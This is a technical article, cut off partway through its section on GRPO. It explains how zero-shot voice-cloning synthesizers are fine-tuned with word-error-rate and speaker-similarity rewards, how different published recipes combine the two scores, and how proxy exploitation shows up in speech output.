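# Training speech synthesis on speaker-similarity and word-error-rate rewards

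## What the two scores measure and why systems are trained on them

Zero-shot voice cloning means synthesizing new text in the voice of a speaker who was absent from the training data. The user supplies a sentence and a short reference recording of the speaker, and the synthesizer returns the sentence in an approximation of that voice. Since 2024, many developers have followed the main training of such systems with a shorter stage that adjusts the synthesizer to improve two automatic scores. Word error rate (WER) measures how far a speech recognizer's transcript of the output departs from the text. Speaker similarity (SIM) relies on a speaker encoder, a network that maps a recording to a vector meant to identify the speaker, and measures how close the output's vector is to the reference recording's. A computer can calculate both scores for every utterance in a training run, which no panel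 of listeners could do. But listeners also care about many qualities that neither score measures, and training can damage those qualities while the scores improve.

### Three kinds of synthesizer

How to train a synthesizer on a score depends on how it produces audio. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a report on Alibaba's open synthesizer of that name, sorts zero-shot systems into three kinds.

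Some systems predict discrete speech tokens. A tokenizer turns recorded audio into a sequence of codes from a fixed inventory. Given the text and the codes of the reference recording, a language model predicts the codes for the new sentence, usually one after another, and a decoder turns them into sound. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example that uses fifteen frames a second and ten codes a frame, so a five-second sentence takes 750 codes. The model samples each code from an explicit probability distribution, which makes it easy to compute the probability of a whole utterance. This matters a great deal once reward training starts.

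Flow-matching systems work with audio features, typically a spectrogram (a grid of energy by time and frequency), rather than tokens. They learn a velocity field that carries random noise to these features. To generate speech, the system starts from noise of the intended length and moves it along the field in a small number of steps, refining all the frames together. A person or another module must set that length beforehand.

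Hybrid systems use a language model followed by a flow-matching stage. The language model picks tokens, which determine the words and their timing, and the flow-matching stage turns the tokens into a spectrogram with the timbre of the reference speaker. CosyVoice 2 is a hybrid, and Du and colleagues concluded from their ablations that its language model mainly handles the content while its flow-matching stage mainly recovers the speaker's identity. Lowering such a system's WER and raising its SIM may therefore require training different stages.

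This classification is already slightly out of date. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from JD.com that generates an utterance patch by patch, like a language model, but fills in each patch by flow matching, without using discrete tokens.

### Word error rate

Take a target text of ten words: "the ferry leaves the north pier at nine every morning". Suppose the recognizer transcribes the synthetic speech as "the ferry leaves the north beer at about nine every morning". A scoring program aligns the two and finds the smallest set of edits that accounts for the difference, here one substitution ("beer" for "pier") and one insertion ("about"). With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the target text,

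$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}=\frac{1+0+1}{10}=0.20$$

or 20%. The divisor is the length of the target text, so a synthesizer that falls into a loop and keeps talking can score above 100%. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters, and it is the usual choice for Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words.

Part of any WER comes from the recognizer's own mistakes. *Seed-TTS* (Anastassiou and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of synthesizers from ByteDance, used the same recognizers to score recordings of people reading the test sentences, and found a WER of 2.14% in English and a CER of 1.25% in Chinese. The synthesizer's CER in Chinese was lower, at 1.12%. On the multilingual benchmark that Clark and colleagues use, the human recordings average 9.49% and ZONOS3-Mini averages 6.71%. The synthesizers probably score better because their speech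 is easier to transcribe, not because they read more accurately than people. In Chinese, a recognizer can also write the wrong one of two characters that sound identical. No change in the speech can remove that error, so *AuK Technical Report* (2026) reports a tolerant error rate alongside the strict one.

WER does not measure how the speaker says the words. This is usually called prosody, and it covers the pitch, timing, stress and phrasing of speech. Pitch is what a listener hears of the fundamental frequency, or F0. A bored reading and a delighted one get the same WER if they produce the same transcript, but WER often favors some deliveries over others. Anastassiou and colleagues observed that a lower WER typically went with more "standardized" speech. When the reference speaker had a strong accent or an expressive manner, output with a lower WER was usually less accented and less varied,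 and so a worse copy of that speaker.

*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a reward that included a judgment of prosody from Google's Gemini model. In an ablation, a system trained on only the remaining rewards scored 62.9 for emotion, down from 92.3 with the full reward, and 65.4 for paralinguistic sounds, such as laughs and sighs, down from 82.1.

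### Speaker similarity

SIM is the cosine of the angle between two speaker-encoder vectors, one from the generated speech (**g**) and one from the reference recording (**r**):

$$\text{SIM}=\frac{\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf r}{\lVert\mathbf g\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf r\rVert}$$

Real encoders output a hundred or more numbers, but this example uses three. If **g** = (1, 2, 2) and **r** = (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, each vector has length 3, and SIM is 8/9, or about 0.89. SIM ranges from −1 to 1, and many reports multiply it by 100.

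In the English test of Anastassiou and colleagues, a second real recording of the target speaker scored 0.730 for similarity to the reference recording, while the clone scored 0.762. They explain that a person's two recordings can differ in speaking style and background, while the synthesizer reproduces the clip it was given. A SIM above the human level therefore means that the output resembles that clip more than another recording of the speaker does. Whether that makes it a better clone depends on what the clip contains besides the speaker's voice.

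In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) used seven speaker encoders to compute vectors for recordings of more than a thousand English speakers. To test what the vectors contain, they trained a simple linear model to predict measured properties of each recording from its vector alone. The model could predict average pitch and several measures of voice quality, but mostly not speaking rate, the lengths of voiced and unvoiced stretches, or the variation in pitch and loudness. This fits the encoders' purpose, since telling speakers apart requires only the features that separate them most reliably. The encoders also compress each utterance into one vector, which retains little information about the speaker's rhythm.

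The vectors also contain information unrelated to identity. Some of it comes from the channel, meaning everything the recording adds to a voice, such as microphone, room, noise and compression. Carbonneau and colleagues tested whether encoders could separate a person's recordings from the same recordings with added white noise. An encoder that responded only to identity could not separate them and would have an error rate of 50%. With noise 20 decibels below the speech, the error rate was 15% to 38%, depending on the encoder. Clip length also affects the vectors, and separating one speaker's short clips from their long ones gave error rates of 30% to 39%. Different encoders can also rank synthesizers differently. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, the rival synthesizer MaskGCT beat CosyVoice 2 on Chinese SIM under one encoder and lost to it under another.

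### Why pretraining optimizes neither score

A synthesizer's main training, called pretraining, consists of small prediction tasks built from existing recordings. A token model learns to give high probability to each code of a real recording, given the text and all the earlier real codes. Its loss is the sum of −log p(code | earlier codes, text). A flow-matching model receives a blend of noise x₀ and real features x₁, (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ for a random t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the features, x₁ − x₀. Neither model generates a whole sentence of its own during pretraining, so no speech recognizer or comparison of speaker vectors scores its output.

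That leaves room for errors that barely affect the loss. A token model that skips a word at generation time has made one improbable choice and then continued fluently. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) also notes that supervised training maximizes the likelihood of the training data, which may not match what listeners prefer, and that step-by-step generation is prone to spurious clicks, pops and odd vocal noises. Simply adding WER to the pretraining loss would not work, because WER counts edits. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves that count unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow.

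Reinforcement learning gets around this, because it needs only the score of a finished output and a way to make that output more or less probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his book on post-training, sets out the parts for text models, and they carry over to speech with little change. The model under training is the policy. Each utterance sampled from it for scoring is a rollout, and the number the rollout receives, here some combination of WER and SIM, is the reward. The advantage of a rollout is how much better it scored than the others for the same prompt. Training then moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

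$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where x is the prompt (text and reference recording), y the rollout, A its advantage and π the probability that the policy assigns to it. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Nothing in the update refers to why a rollout scored well.

Without a constraint, this procedure can train the policy to produce audio that sounds little like speech. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the synthesizer from before reward training, called the reference model, and subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward. The penalty is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own rollouts. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favor utterances that the reference model would rarely produce. The penalty limits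 how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it penalizes useful and harmful changes equally if they move the policy the same distance.

### Weak proxies and exploited ones

WER and SIM are proxies for intelligible speech in the right voice. Proxies fail in two ways, and only one of them gets worse with training. The standard warning about proxies, Goodhart's law, comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy targets and is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is too sweeping to be of much use to someone choosing a reward, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

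Suppose the score of a rollout is q + e, where q is the quality a listener would report and e is everything else that affects the score. If a recognizer mistranscribes a rare surname however clearly it is pronounced, e includes the same penalty for every rollout of that sentence, and comparing the rollouts cancels it. If e varies at random instead, it averages out over many prompts. Training on such a weak proxy is slow, but the updates move the model in the right direction on average.

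When e depends on something the policy controls, training raises e along with q. For example, recognizers make fewer mistakes on slow, careful speech, and speaker encoders respond to background noise and room acoustics. Once the easy improvements in q are gone, most of the remaining reward comes from raising e. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not improve, or harms, what the reward was meant to measure.

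A high correlation between a score and listeners' ratings before training does little to ensure that the score stays reliable once a system is trained to raise it. *Pretraining Strategies, Waveform Model Choice, and Acoustic Configurations* (2020) found a high correlation, 0.89, between speaker cosines and listeners' ratings of similarity, but the study used the cosine to evaluate its synthesizers, not to train them. Reward training pushes a system toward unusual outputs, and the correlation was measured on ordinary ones.

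A scorer that played no part in training provides a more telling check. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?*, had an AI agent design reward training for CosyVoice 2 and kept a separate set of scorers for the final evaluation. One of the agent's rewards came from UTMOS22, a network that predicts how natural listeners would find a recording. On Chinese speech, the gain on UTMOS22 overstated the gain on the held-out UTMOSv2 by 43% to 56%. The held-out score still rose from 3.12 to 3.30 on the ordinary Chinese test set, and the share of bad cases across the evaluation fell from 13.4% to 6.1%. Training had therefore both exploited the UTMOS22 reward and improved the speech, which is probably the usual outcome.

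### From yardstick to target

The 2020 study computed its cosine similarities with a different encoder from the one that supplied speaker information to its synthesizer, so that the measurement would be independent. In 2024, the same kind of score was used as a training target.

*Seed-TTS*, published in June 2024, set a test protocol that later systems still use, with named recognizers for English and Chinese and a named encoder for SIM. Anastassiou and colleagues also trained their synthesizer on WER and SIM with REINFORCE, a basic form of the update above. On a set of deliberately hard sentences, the error rate fell from 7.59% to 6.42%, while SIM hardly moved, from 0.776 to 0.782. Listeners preferred the trained version in 44.1% of comparisons and the original in 30.9%. On the raters' scale of −2 to +2, the difference was 0.14, not far above the 0.1 that the report treats as negligible.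 The report also describes reward hacking, in which the speech became slower and more clearly pronounced but sounded less natural.

Others quickly took up the idea. In December 2024 Du and colleagues used both scores to sort outputs into preferred and rejected ones for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs. The reward in *TTS-1 Technical Report*, from July 2025, includes speaker similarity. By the autumn of 2026 the combination had become routine. *AuK Technical Report* rewards correct content and speaker similarity on 10,000 Chinese and English prompts, and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* rewards both to fix problems with tongue twisters, long repetitive sentences and inconsistent voices. JoyAI-Voice 2.0 had the lowest average error rate in its comparison on the *Seed-TTS* test, 2.51%, but its average SIM of 74.8 was well below the 79.2 of dots.tts, which had the next-lowest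 error rate.

ZONOS3-Mini, from November 2026, shows how similar training rewards and evaluation metrics have become. Clark and colleagues first used DPO to reduce runaway and truncated outputs, then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to "directly optimize" SIM and WER. GRPO samples several rollouts per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the synthesizer took a speaker vector as its input, the two stages together lowered WER from 8.00% to 6.71% and raised SIM from 79.8 to 81.2. The evaluation used the same speaker encoder as the reward, and the same speech recognizer except in English.

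## Turning the two scores into one reward

GRPO ranks the rollouts for a prompt by one number, so training on both WER and SIM requires merging them. Dropping one is risky. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward training for flow-matching synthesizers, reports that a model trained on a single reward often raised that reward at the expense of other metrics. The merged reward determines how much extra similarity makes up for a wrong word. In some published rewards, that amount is much smaller than the weights suggest.

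Only differences within a group affect the advantage, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

### The error term

The simplest error term is 1 − WER, which Wang and colleagues use for English, with 1 − CER for Chinese. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* uses −WER, which produces the same advantages. With either term, each additional error lowers the reward by the same amount. Other rewards use a curve instead. The reward in *TTS-1 Technical Report* contains exp(−2.5·WER). Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, use 1 − tanh(3·CER), where tanh rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) describes a flatter line, 1 − WER/2, which reaches zero only at a WER of 200%.

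| Error term | WER 0 | WER 0.1 | WER 0.5 | WER 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − WER | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 − WER/2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| exp(−2.5·WER) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 1 − tanh(3·WER) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

The steepest of these curves drops by 0.29 at the first wrong word in a ten-word sentence, but by only 0.09 between five wrong words and ten. That suits a synthesizer that rarely fails. A straight line is safer for one that often skips or loops, because it still rewards improving a terrible rollout to a bad one.

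Once every rollout in a group is correct, the error term contributes nothing to the advantage, because any function of WER gives equal values to rollouts with equal WER. Current systems reach this point quickly. When Wang and colleagues trained the flow-matching stage of CosyVoice 3.0, the recognizer reward leveled off near 0.99. Liu and colleagues plotted about 8,000 utterances from two synthesizers before any reward training, and the CER reward was exactly 1 for most of them. The recognizer's log-likelihood and attention still vary after WER stops varying. Error rates over individual speech sounds keep varying a little longer than WER, but eventually stop too.

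**Log-likelihood.** Liu and colleagues play the rollout to a recognizer, Whisper-large-v3. Instead of letting it write its own transcript, they make it step through the target text and record the probability that it gives to each correct token ȳₙ, given the earlier tokens and the encoded audio e:

$$\text{NLL}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(\bar y_n\mid \bar y_{<n},\,e)$$

Their likelihood reward is exp(−NLL/3). Suppose the recognizer perfectly transcribes two rollouts of the sentence about the ferry and the north pier, but gives "pier" a probability of 0.95 in the first and 0.55 in the second. If the remaining probabilities are the same in both, both have a WER of zero, but the second's likelihood reward is 17% lower.

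As one would expect, the likelihood term helped more than the CER term in languages where CosyVoice 2 already made few mistakes. Training on CER alone barely changed the error rate in Chinese (1.41% to 1.34%) or English (2.46% to 2.43%), while training on likelihood alone lowered it to 0.98% and 2.36%. In Korean, where the error rate started at 8.58%, CER alone did slightly better, lowering it to 6.37%, compared with 6.59% for likelihood alone. The Chinese result is the most convincing because Liu and colleagues evaluated Chinese with a different recognizer, Paraformer, but used the training scorer again for the other languages.

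The drawback is that likelihood keeps rewarding the policy for speech that is easier to recognize, even after every word is right. That speech may be clearer, but it may also be slower or more standard than the reference speaker's.

Some systems compare speech sounds instead of words. In *SwanVoice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a flow-matching synthesizer for long monologues and dialogues. For its reward, they run a recognizer that outputs phones, the individual sounds of speech, then join each phone to its tone and compute an error rate over these units. They wanted the reward to check the reading rather than the character, because many Chinese characters have more than one reading (行 is *xíng* in "to walk" and *háng* in "bank"). *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a Cantonese system that compares romanized syllables, because so many Cantonese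 characters sound alike.

AuK's reward uses both error rates. The tolerant rate determines whether a rollout counts as correct, and the strict rate, mixed with the log-likelihood, is used to rank rollouts more finely.

A ten-word English sentence has about thirty phones, so phone errors distinguish some rollouts that have the same WER. However, SwanVoice, which was trained with a phone reward, had a content error rate of 17.2% on a test of expressive monologue, compared with an average of about 12% for ten open-source systems. That figure reflects the whole system, including its pretraining, so it is only weak evidence against the reward.

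**Attention.** A WER penalty applies to the whole utterance even when only one word went wrong. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward*, propose a word-level alternative called W3AR. As Whisper's decoder steps through the target text, it distributes a total attention weight of 1 over the audio frames for each text token. Write A(t, j) for the weight that token t places on frame j, and j*(t) for the frame with the most weight. W3AR computes two scores from this map:

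$$R_{\text{purity}}(t)=\sum_{|j-j^*(t)|\le 3}A(t,j),\qquad R_{\text{mono}}(t)=\tanh\!\big(0.1\,[\,j^*(t)-j^*(t-1)\,]\big)$$

Purity is the share of attention within three frames of the peak. A mumbled word scatters attention, which lowers its purity. Monotonicity measures whether the peak moves forward from one token to the next, which it fails to do when the speech stutters or stalls. Wang and Sun average the two scores for each word and compare the result with the same word's average in the other seven rollouts. When a word is garbled, training then makes that word's audio tokens less probable without penalizing the rest of the sentence.

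With this reward, the WER of the original CosyVoice fell from 5.25% to 3.21% on speakers from LibriTTS, an audiobook corpus, and from 8.92% to 4.54% on speakers from other corpora. Both scores contributed to the gain, since WER on LibriTTS was 4.15% without purity and 4.98% without monotonicity. The reward used Whisper-large-v2 and the evaluation used Whisper-medium, which may share some of its errors, so the results may somewhat overstate the gain in WER. But listeners also favored the W3AR version on LibriTTS speakers, preferring it in 39.2% of pairs and the original in 29.7%.

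The monotonicity formula rewards stretching words out as well as keeping them in order, because its value rises with the distance between peaks, from 0.46 for a step of five frames to 0.76 for a step of ten. Wang and Sun did not measure speaking rate, so their figures cannot rule out such stretching. Anyone reimplementing the method also has to choose one of Whisper's many attention heads, since the formula assumes a single map.

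*M5-TTS* (2026) describes a simpler way to localize the penalty. The method compares the transcript with the text character by character and assigns each error to the audio frames where it occurs. It is almost as precise as W3AR, but there are no errors to assign when the transcript is correct.

### The similarity term

The cosine is continuous, so rollouts almost never tie on it. SwanVoice and AuK use it raw. TTS-1's developers rescale it to (cos + 1)/2, so that it runs from 0 to 1 like their other terms. This halves every difference, so two rollouts with cosines of 0.70 and 0.74 end up 0.02 apart. In a plain sum, this effectively halves the weight on similarity. If the developer later divides the term by its standard deviation, the rescaling has no effect.

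*Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* divides the cosine by 0.85 and caps the result at 1. A cap can avoid rewarding the policy for more similarity than a second real recording of the speaker would have, but 0.85 is too high to do this. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, real Chinese recordings average only 0.755 under an encoder of the same WavLM family.

The choice of encoder is a bigger decision. TTS-1's developers reward similarity under WavLM-large, and WavLM-based encoders also produce the SIM scores reported for most systems on the *Seed-TTS* test. A developer who rewards that score and then reports it is evaluating the model with the scorer used to train it. Wang and colleagues instead reward similarity under ERes2Net and keep WavLM for evaluation. This takes no extra work and is the better default.

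Similarity scores from different encoders also fall in different ranges. Before reward training, CosyVoice 3.0 scored 0.777 under WavLM and 0.830 under ERes2Net on the same Chinese test. The difference in level cancels within a group, but a difference in spread does not, so a weight tuned for one encoder may be wrong for another.

### Adding the terms

Suppose the policy produces four rollouts of one sentence. The table shows their scores and three ways of combining 1 − WER with the cosine. The standardized sum subtracts each term's group mean and divides the result by the term's group standard deviation before adding the two terms.

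| Rollout | WER | Cosine | Raw sum | Standardized sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.70 | −0.44 | 0.8235 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.74 | +1.35 | 0.8506 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 1.66 | +1.04 | 0.8241 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.52 | −1.95 | 0.7579 |

Under the raw sum, rollout 1 scores higher than rollout 3, 1.70 to 1.66. Standardization reverses the order, so the update makes rollout 3 more probable and rollout 1 less probable, even though rollout 3 has a wrong word and rollout 1 has none.

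This happens because the cosine varies less than the error term, with a standard deviation of 0.022 compared with 0.083. When each term is divided by its standard deviation, the cosine gap of 0.06 between rollouts 1 and 3 becomes 2.68 units, while one wrong word in ten becomes 1.21.

Developers standardize anyway because the term with the larger spread dominates a raw sum, whatever weights they choose. Wang and colleagues divide each term by its standard deviation over the whole batch, then apply weights of 1 for similarity, 1 for the recognizer and 0.4 for predicted audio quality. The weights then reflect each term's relative influence on the reward, but high similarity can still offset errors.

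Dividing by the standard deviation of a single group also inflates trivial differences. If eight correct rollouts have cosines between 0.740 and 0.741, the division turns that difference of a thousandth into advantages as large as those in any other group. TTS-1's developers avoid this by subtracting the group mean without dividing. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* keeps the division but sets a minimum of 0.005 on the divisor for the combined WER and SIM score. Dividing by the standard deviation of the batch also helps, because the advantages in a nearly uniform group then stay small.

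### Stopping one score from paying for the other

Some developers use a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs. For equal weights it is

$$H(a,b)=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean of 1.0 and 0.2 is 0.33, well below their ordinary average of 0.6. Liu and colleagues combine their CER and likelihood rewards with a weighted harmonic mean, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) uses the same formula and weights. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, the harmonic mean is meant to keep the model from improving intelligibility at the expense of prosody, or the reverse.

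With WER and SIM, the harmonic mean can give more weight to the wrong term. In the table, it also puts rollout 3 just above rollout 1. The lower input in voice cloning is usually the cosine, at around 0.7, while 1 − WER is close to 1. Near those values, a gain in cosine raises the harmonic mean about twice as much as an equal gain in accuracy. Replacing 1 − WER with the steeper 1 − tanh(3·WER) fixes this case, as rollout 3 drops to 0.73 and rollout 1 stays at 0.82.

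Wang and colleagues also tried assigning each prompt at random to only one of the rewards. Every rollout in a group is then scored on the same reward, so the rewards' relative scales no longer matter. But on a prompt assigned to similarity, rollout 3 scores highest of the four despite its error, and training has to correct that error on some other prompt. In their runs this scheme improved more slowly and less steadily than the weighted sum.

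*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes a blunter method, a threshold. The reward is zero whenever CER exceeds a set limit, and otherwise combines a style score with a content penalty. Applied to the four rollouts with a CER limit of 0.05 and the cosine as the style score, this rule would give rewards of 0.70, 0.74, 0 and 0. Rollout 3 would get zero however high its similarity. The drawback is that the gap between rollouts that pass the limit and those that fail it is so large that the difference between rollouts 1 and 2 has little effect.

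*AuK Technical Report* describes a method that keeps the resolution. AuK's developers standardize the content score over the whole group, but they standardize the cosine only among rollouts whose tolerant error rate is zero. If we apply this to the example with 1 − WER as the content score, equal weights and no similarity term for rollouts with errors, only rollouts 1 and 2 have a similarity term, and their cosines become −1 and +1. Rollout 3 has the highest cosine but gets no similarity term because its tolerant error rate is above zero. The totals for the four rollouts are −0.10, +1.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

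This protection prevents high similarity from making up for errors, but low similarity can still put a correct rollout below one with errors. If rollout 3 had a WER of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would get +0.15 and rollout 1 would get −0.24, so the order would flip again. A smaller weight on similarity or a steeper content score makes this less likely. Giving every rollout with errors the lowest similarity value found among the correct ones would rule it out.

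AuK's rule also shifts the emphasis of training automatically. While few rollouts are correct, the content score mostly determines their ranking, and as more become correct, the cosine ranks more of them. JoyAI-Voice 2.0 made a similar shift manually. It weighted the error and similarity terms 5:1 for the first few hundred steps, then switched to 1:5 because the recognizer reward had begun to fluctuate and no longer gave much information about progress.

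### Four published recipes

| Recipe | Error term | Similarity term | Reward scorers | Weights and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TTS-1 Technical Report* | exp(−2.5·WER) | (cos + 1)/2 | Whisper-large-v3; WavLM-large | 1:1, plus an equal weight on predicted audio quality; group mean subtracted |
| Li and colleagues (SwanVoice) | exp(−phone error rate) | cos | Phone recognizer; speaker-verification encoder from Microsoft's UniSpeech repository | Plain average; group mean subtracted, result clipped |
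| *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* | −WER | cos | Not named | 5:1, later 1:5; group mean subtracted, divided by batch standard deviation |
| *AuK Technical Report* | (1 − γ)(1 + 4·exp(−E/τ)) + γ(1 + 4·exp(−NLL)) | cos, compared only among correct rollouts | Off-the-shelf recognizers and speaker-verification model | γ sets the mix within the error term; content and similarity standardized separately |

In AuK's error term, E is the strict error rate, and τ sets how sharply the score falls as errors accumulate.

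The gain in cosine similarity that offsets one error per ten words is a better guide to how these rewards behave than the weights alone. Under TTS-1's formula, that gain is 0.44, far more than rollouts of the same sentence are likely to differ by, so errors dominate despite the equal weights. The gain is only 0.10 in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, even though its weights of 0.7 and 0.3 appear to favor accuracy.

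SwanVoice's plain average gives about the same figure, 0.095, but it counts errors in phones. A similarity gain of 0.033 offsets one wrong phone in a thirty-phone sentence, even though that error can change a word. For JoyAI-Voice 2.0, the figure depends on the batch. With the standard deviations from the four-rollout example, it would be 0.13 in the first phase and 0.005 in the second, when almost any gain in similarity would outweigh a wrong word. Under AuK's rule, no gain in similarity can outweigh a wrong word.

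The benchmark results don't follow these figures. On the *Seed-TTS* test, AuK averaged an error rate of 2.65% and a SIM of 0.795. JoyAI-Voice 2.0, which spent the later part of its training with similarity weighted five to one, had slightly fewer errors and a lower SIM. The late weighting evidently did not ruin its accuracy, perhaps because by then most groups contained few errors for higher similarity to outweigh. The two systems also differ in architecture, data and pretraining, any of which could affect the results more than the reward formula. To learn whether a constraint like AuK's is worth adding, a developer would have to train the same synthesizer with and without it, and count how often the rollouts with positive advantages contain errors.

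## Training models that predict speech tokens

Once a developer has settled on a reward, the next step is to change the model's parameters so that the reward rises. Token models make this fairly easy, because the log-probability of a whole utterance is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

DPO uses this sum to train on a fixed set of ranked pairs, and GRPO uses it to reinforce utterances the model has just produced. Differentiable reward optimization (DiffRO) passes gradients back through a recognizer that takes speech tokens as input, so it doesn't need the probability of a finished utterance.

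### DPO

The developer samples several outputs per prompt from the existing synthesizer, scores them, and saves a good one and a bad one as a pair. After that, the scorers are no longer needed. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

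where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β determines how far apart the two log-ratios must move before the loss flattens out.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that some time later the log-ratio is +5 for the preferred output and −3 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1,

$$L=-\log\sigma(0.1\,[5-(-3)])=-\log\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.37$$

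A log-ratio of +5 makes the preferred output about 148 times as probable as before. Spread over the 125 tokens of a five-second sentence in CosyVoice 2, this is an increase of about 4% per token. The gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(0.8) = 0.31, down from 0.5 at the start of training, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −2 and −10 would also give 0.37, even though both outputs have become less probable. DPO can therefore make a good utterance less probable, as long as the probability of the bad one falls by a larger factor. Adding the supervised loss on the preferred output would counteract this, and *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (2026) tests such a combination.

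Most of the work in DPO is choosing the pairs. In *Koel-TTS*, a paper on an NVIDIA synthesizer, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually careful procedure. They had a language model write 800 difficult texts full of repeated words and alliteration, and combined each with ten reference recordings. They then added 50,000 ordinary sentences, for a total of 58,000 prompts. The synthesizer produced six outputs for each prompt. A recognizer was used to score the outputs on CER, and a speaker encoder to score them on SIM.

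The method ranks the outputs by Pareto fronts instead of merging the two scores into one number. The first front contains every output that no other output beats, where beating means being better on one score and at least as good on the other. The method then removes that front and finds the next one among the remaining outputs, repeating until all are ranked. Within a front, the output with fewer errors ranks higher.

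The four rollouts from the previous section have error rates of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and cosines of 0.70, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.72. The first front holds rollouts 2 and 3, and the second holds rollouts 1 and 4, so the order is 2, 3, 1, 4. Rollout 3 again ranks above rollout 1 despite its wrong word. For DPO, however, Hussain and colleagues use only the top and bottom outputs, here 2 and 4. They also discard any pair whose preferred output is worse on either score, so no pair trains the model to accept an error in exchange for similarity.

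They also tried a variant, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which pairs each of the top two outputs with each of the bottom two. The discarding rule matters more here, because it removes one of the four possible pairs in the example, the one that prefers rollout 3 to rollout 1. DPO's loss keeps falling as the bracketed difference grows, but RPO's is lowest when that difference, multiplied by β, equals a constant times the gap in reward. A pair with nearly equal rewards therefore calls for only a small change.

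Hussain and colleagues report that this training improved intelligibility and speaker similarity, and also naturalness, which neither score measures.

DPO did less well in the CosyVoice 2 report. Du and colleagues applied it to a version of the synthesizer fine-tuned on one fast-talking speaker with a complex voice, using 10,000 pairs ranked by WER and SIM. WER on that speaker's test set fell from 7.15% to 6.83%, but on the hard sentences of the Seed-TTS test it rose from 7.90% to 8.31%. Du and colleagues suggest that these sentences contain many repeated phrases, and that the model had learned from DPO to treat repetition as a sign of a rejected output.

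A later experiment suggests that the choice of pairs caused this problem. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, started from a fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 with the same three scores on the *Seed-TTS* test. They picked each pair from five samples per text, again by WER and SIM, and DPO lowered the hard-set error rate to 6.74%. Developers who use DPO should still test sentences with legitimate repetition separately, because an average over ordinary text would hide errors on them. *AlignDPO* (2026) addresses hallucinated content more directly by adding a term for the alignment between text and speech to the DPO loss.

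It isn't clear how much DPO benefits from the rejected outputs. In *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) compared DPO with fine-tuning on only the best output for each prompt. They counted catastrophic failures, meaning near-silence, an early stop or a WER above 50%. On difficult prompts, Llasa-1B, an open token synthesizer, failed 19.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on the best outputs reduced this to 9.6% and DPO to 8.3%, a difference of two utterances out of 156.

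The lowest failure rates came from repeating the process for three rounds, with new samples from the updated model each time. DPO then failed once in 78 attempts and plain fine-tuning failed twice. Asaria and colleagues warn that the evaluation was small and that these results were the best of many conditions. If the result holds up, drawing new samples from the updated model matters more than training on rejected samples.

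### GRPO

GRPO, which comes from DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematical reasoning, draws fresh samples throughout training. For each prompt:

1. The current policy samples a group of G utterances.
2. The decoder turns their tokens into audio, and the scorers compute a reward Rᵢ for each.
3. The advantage is Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R), taken over the group.
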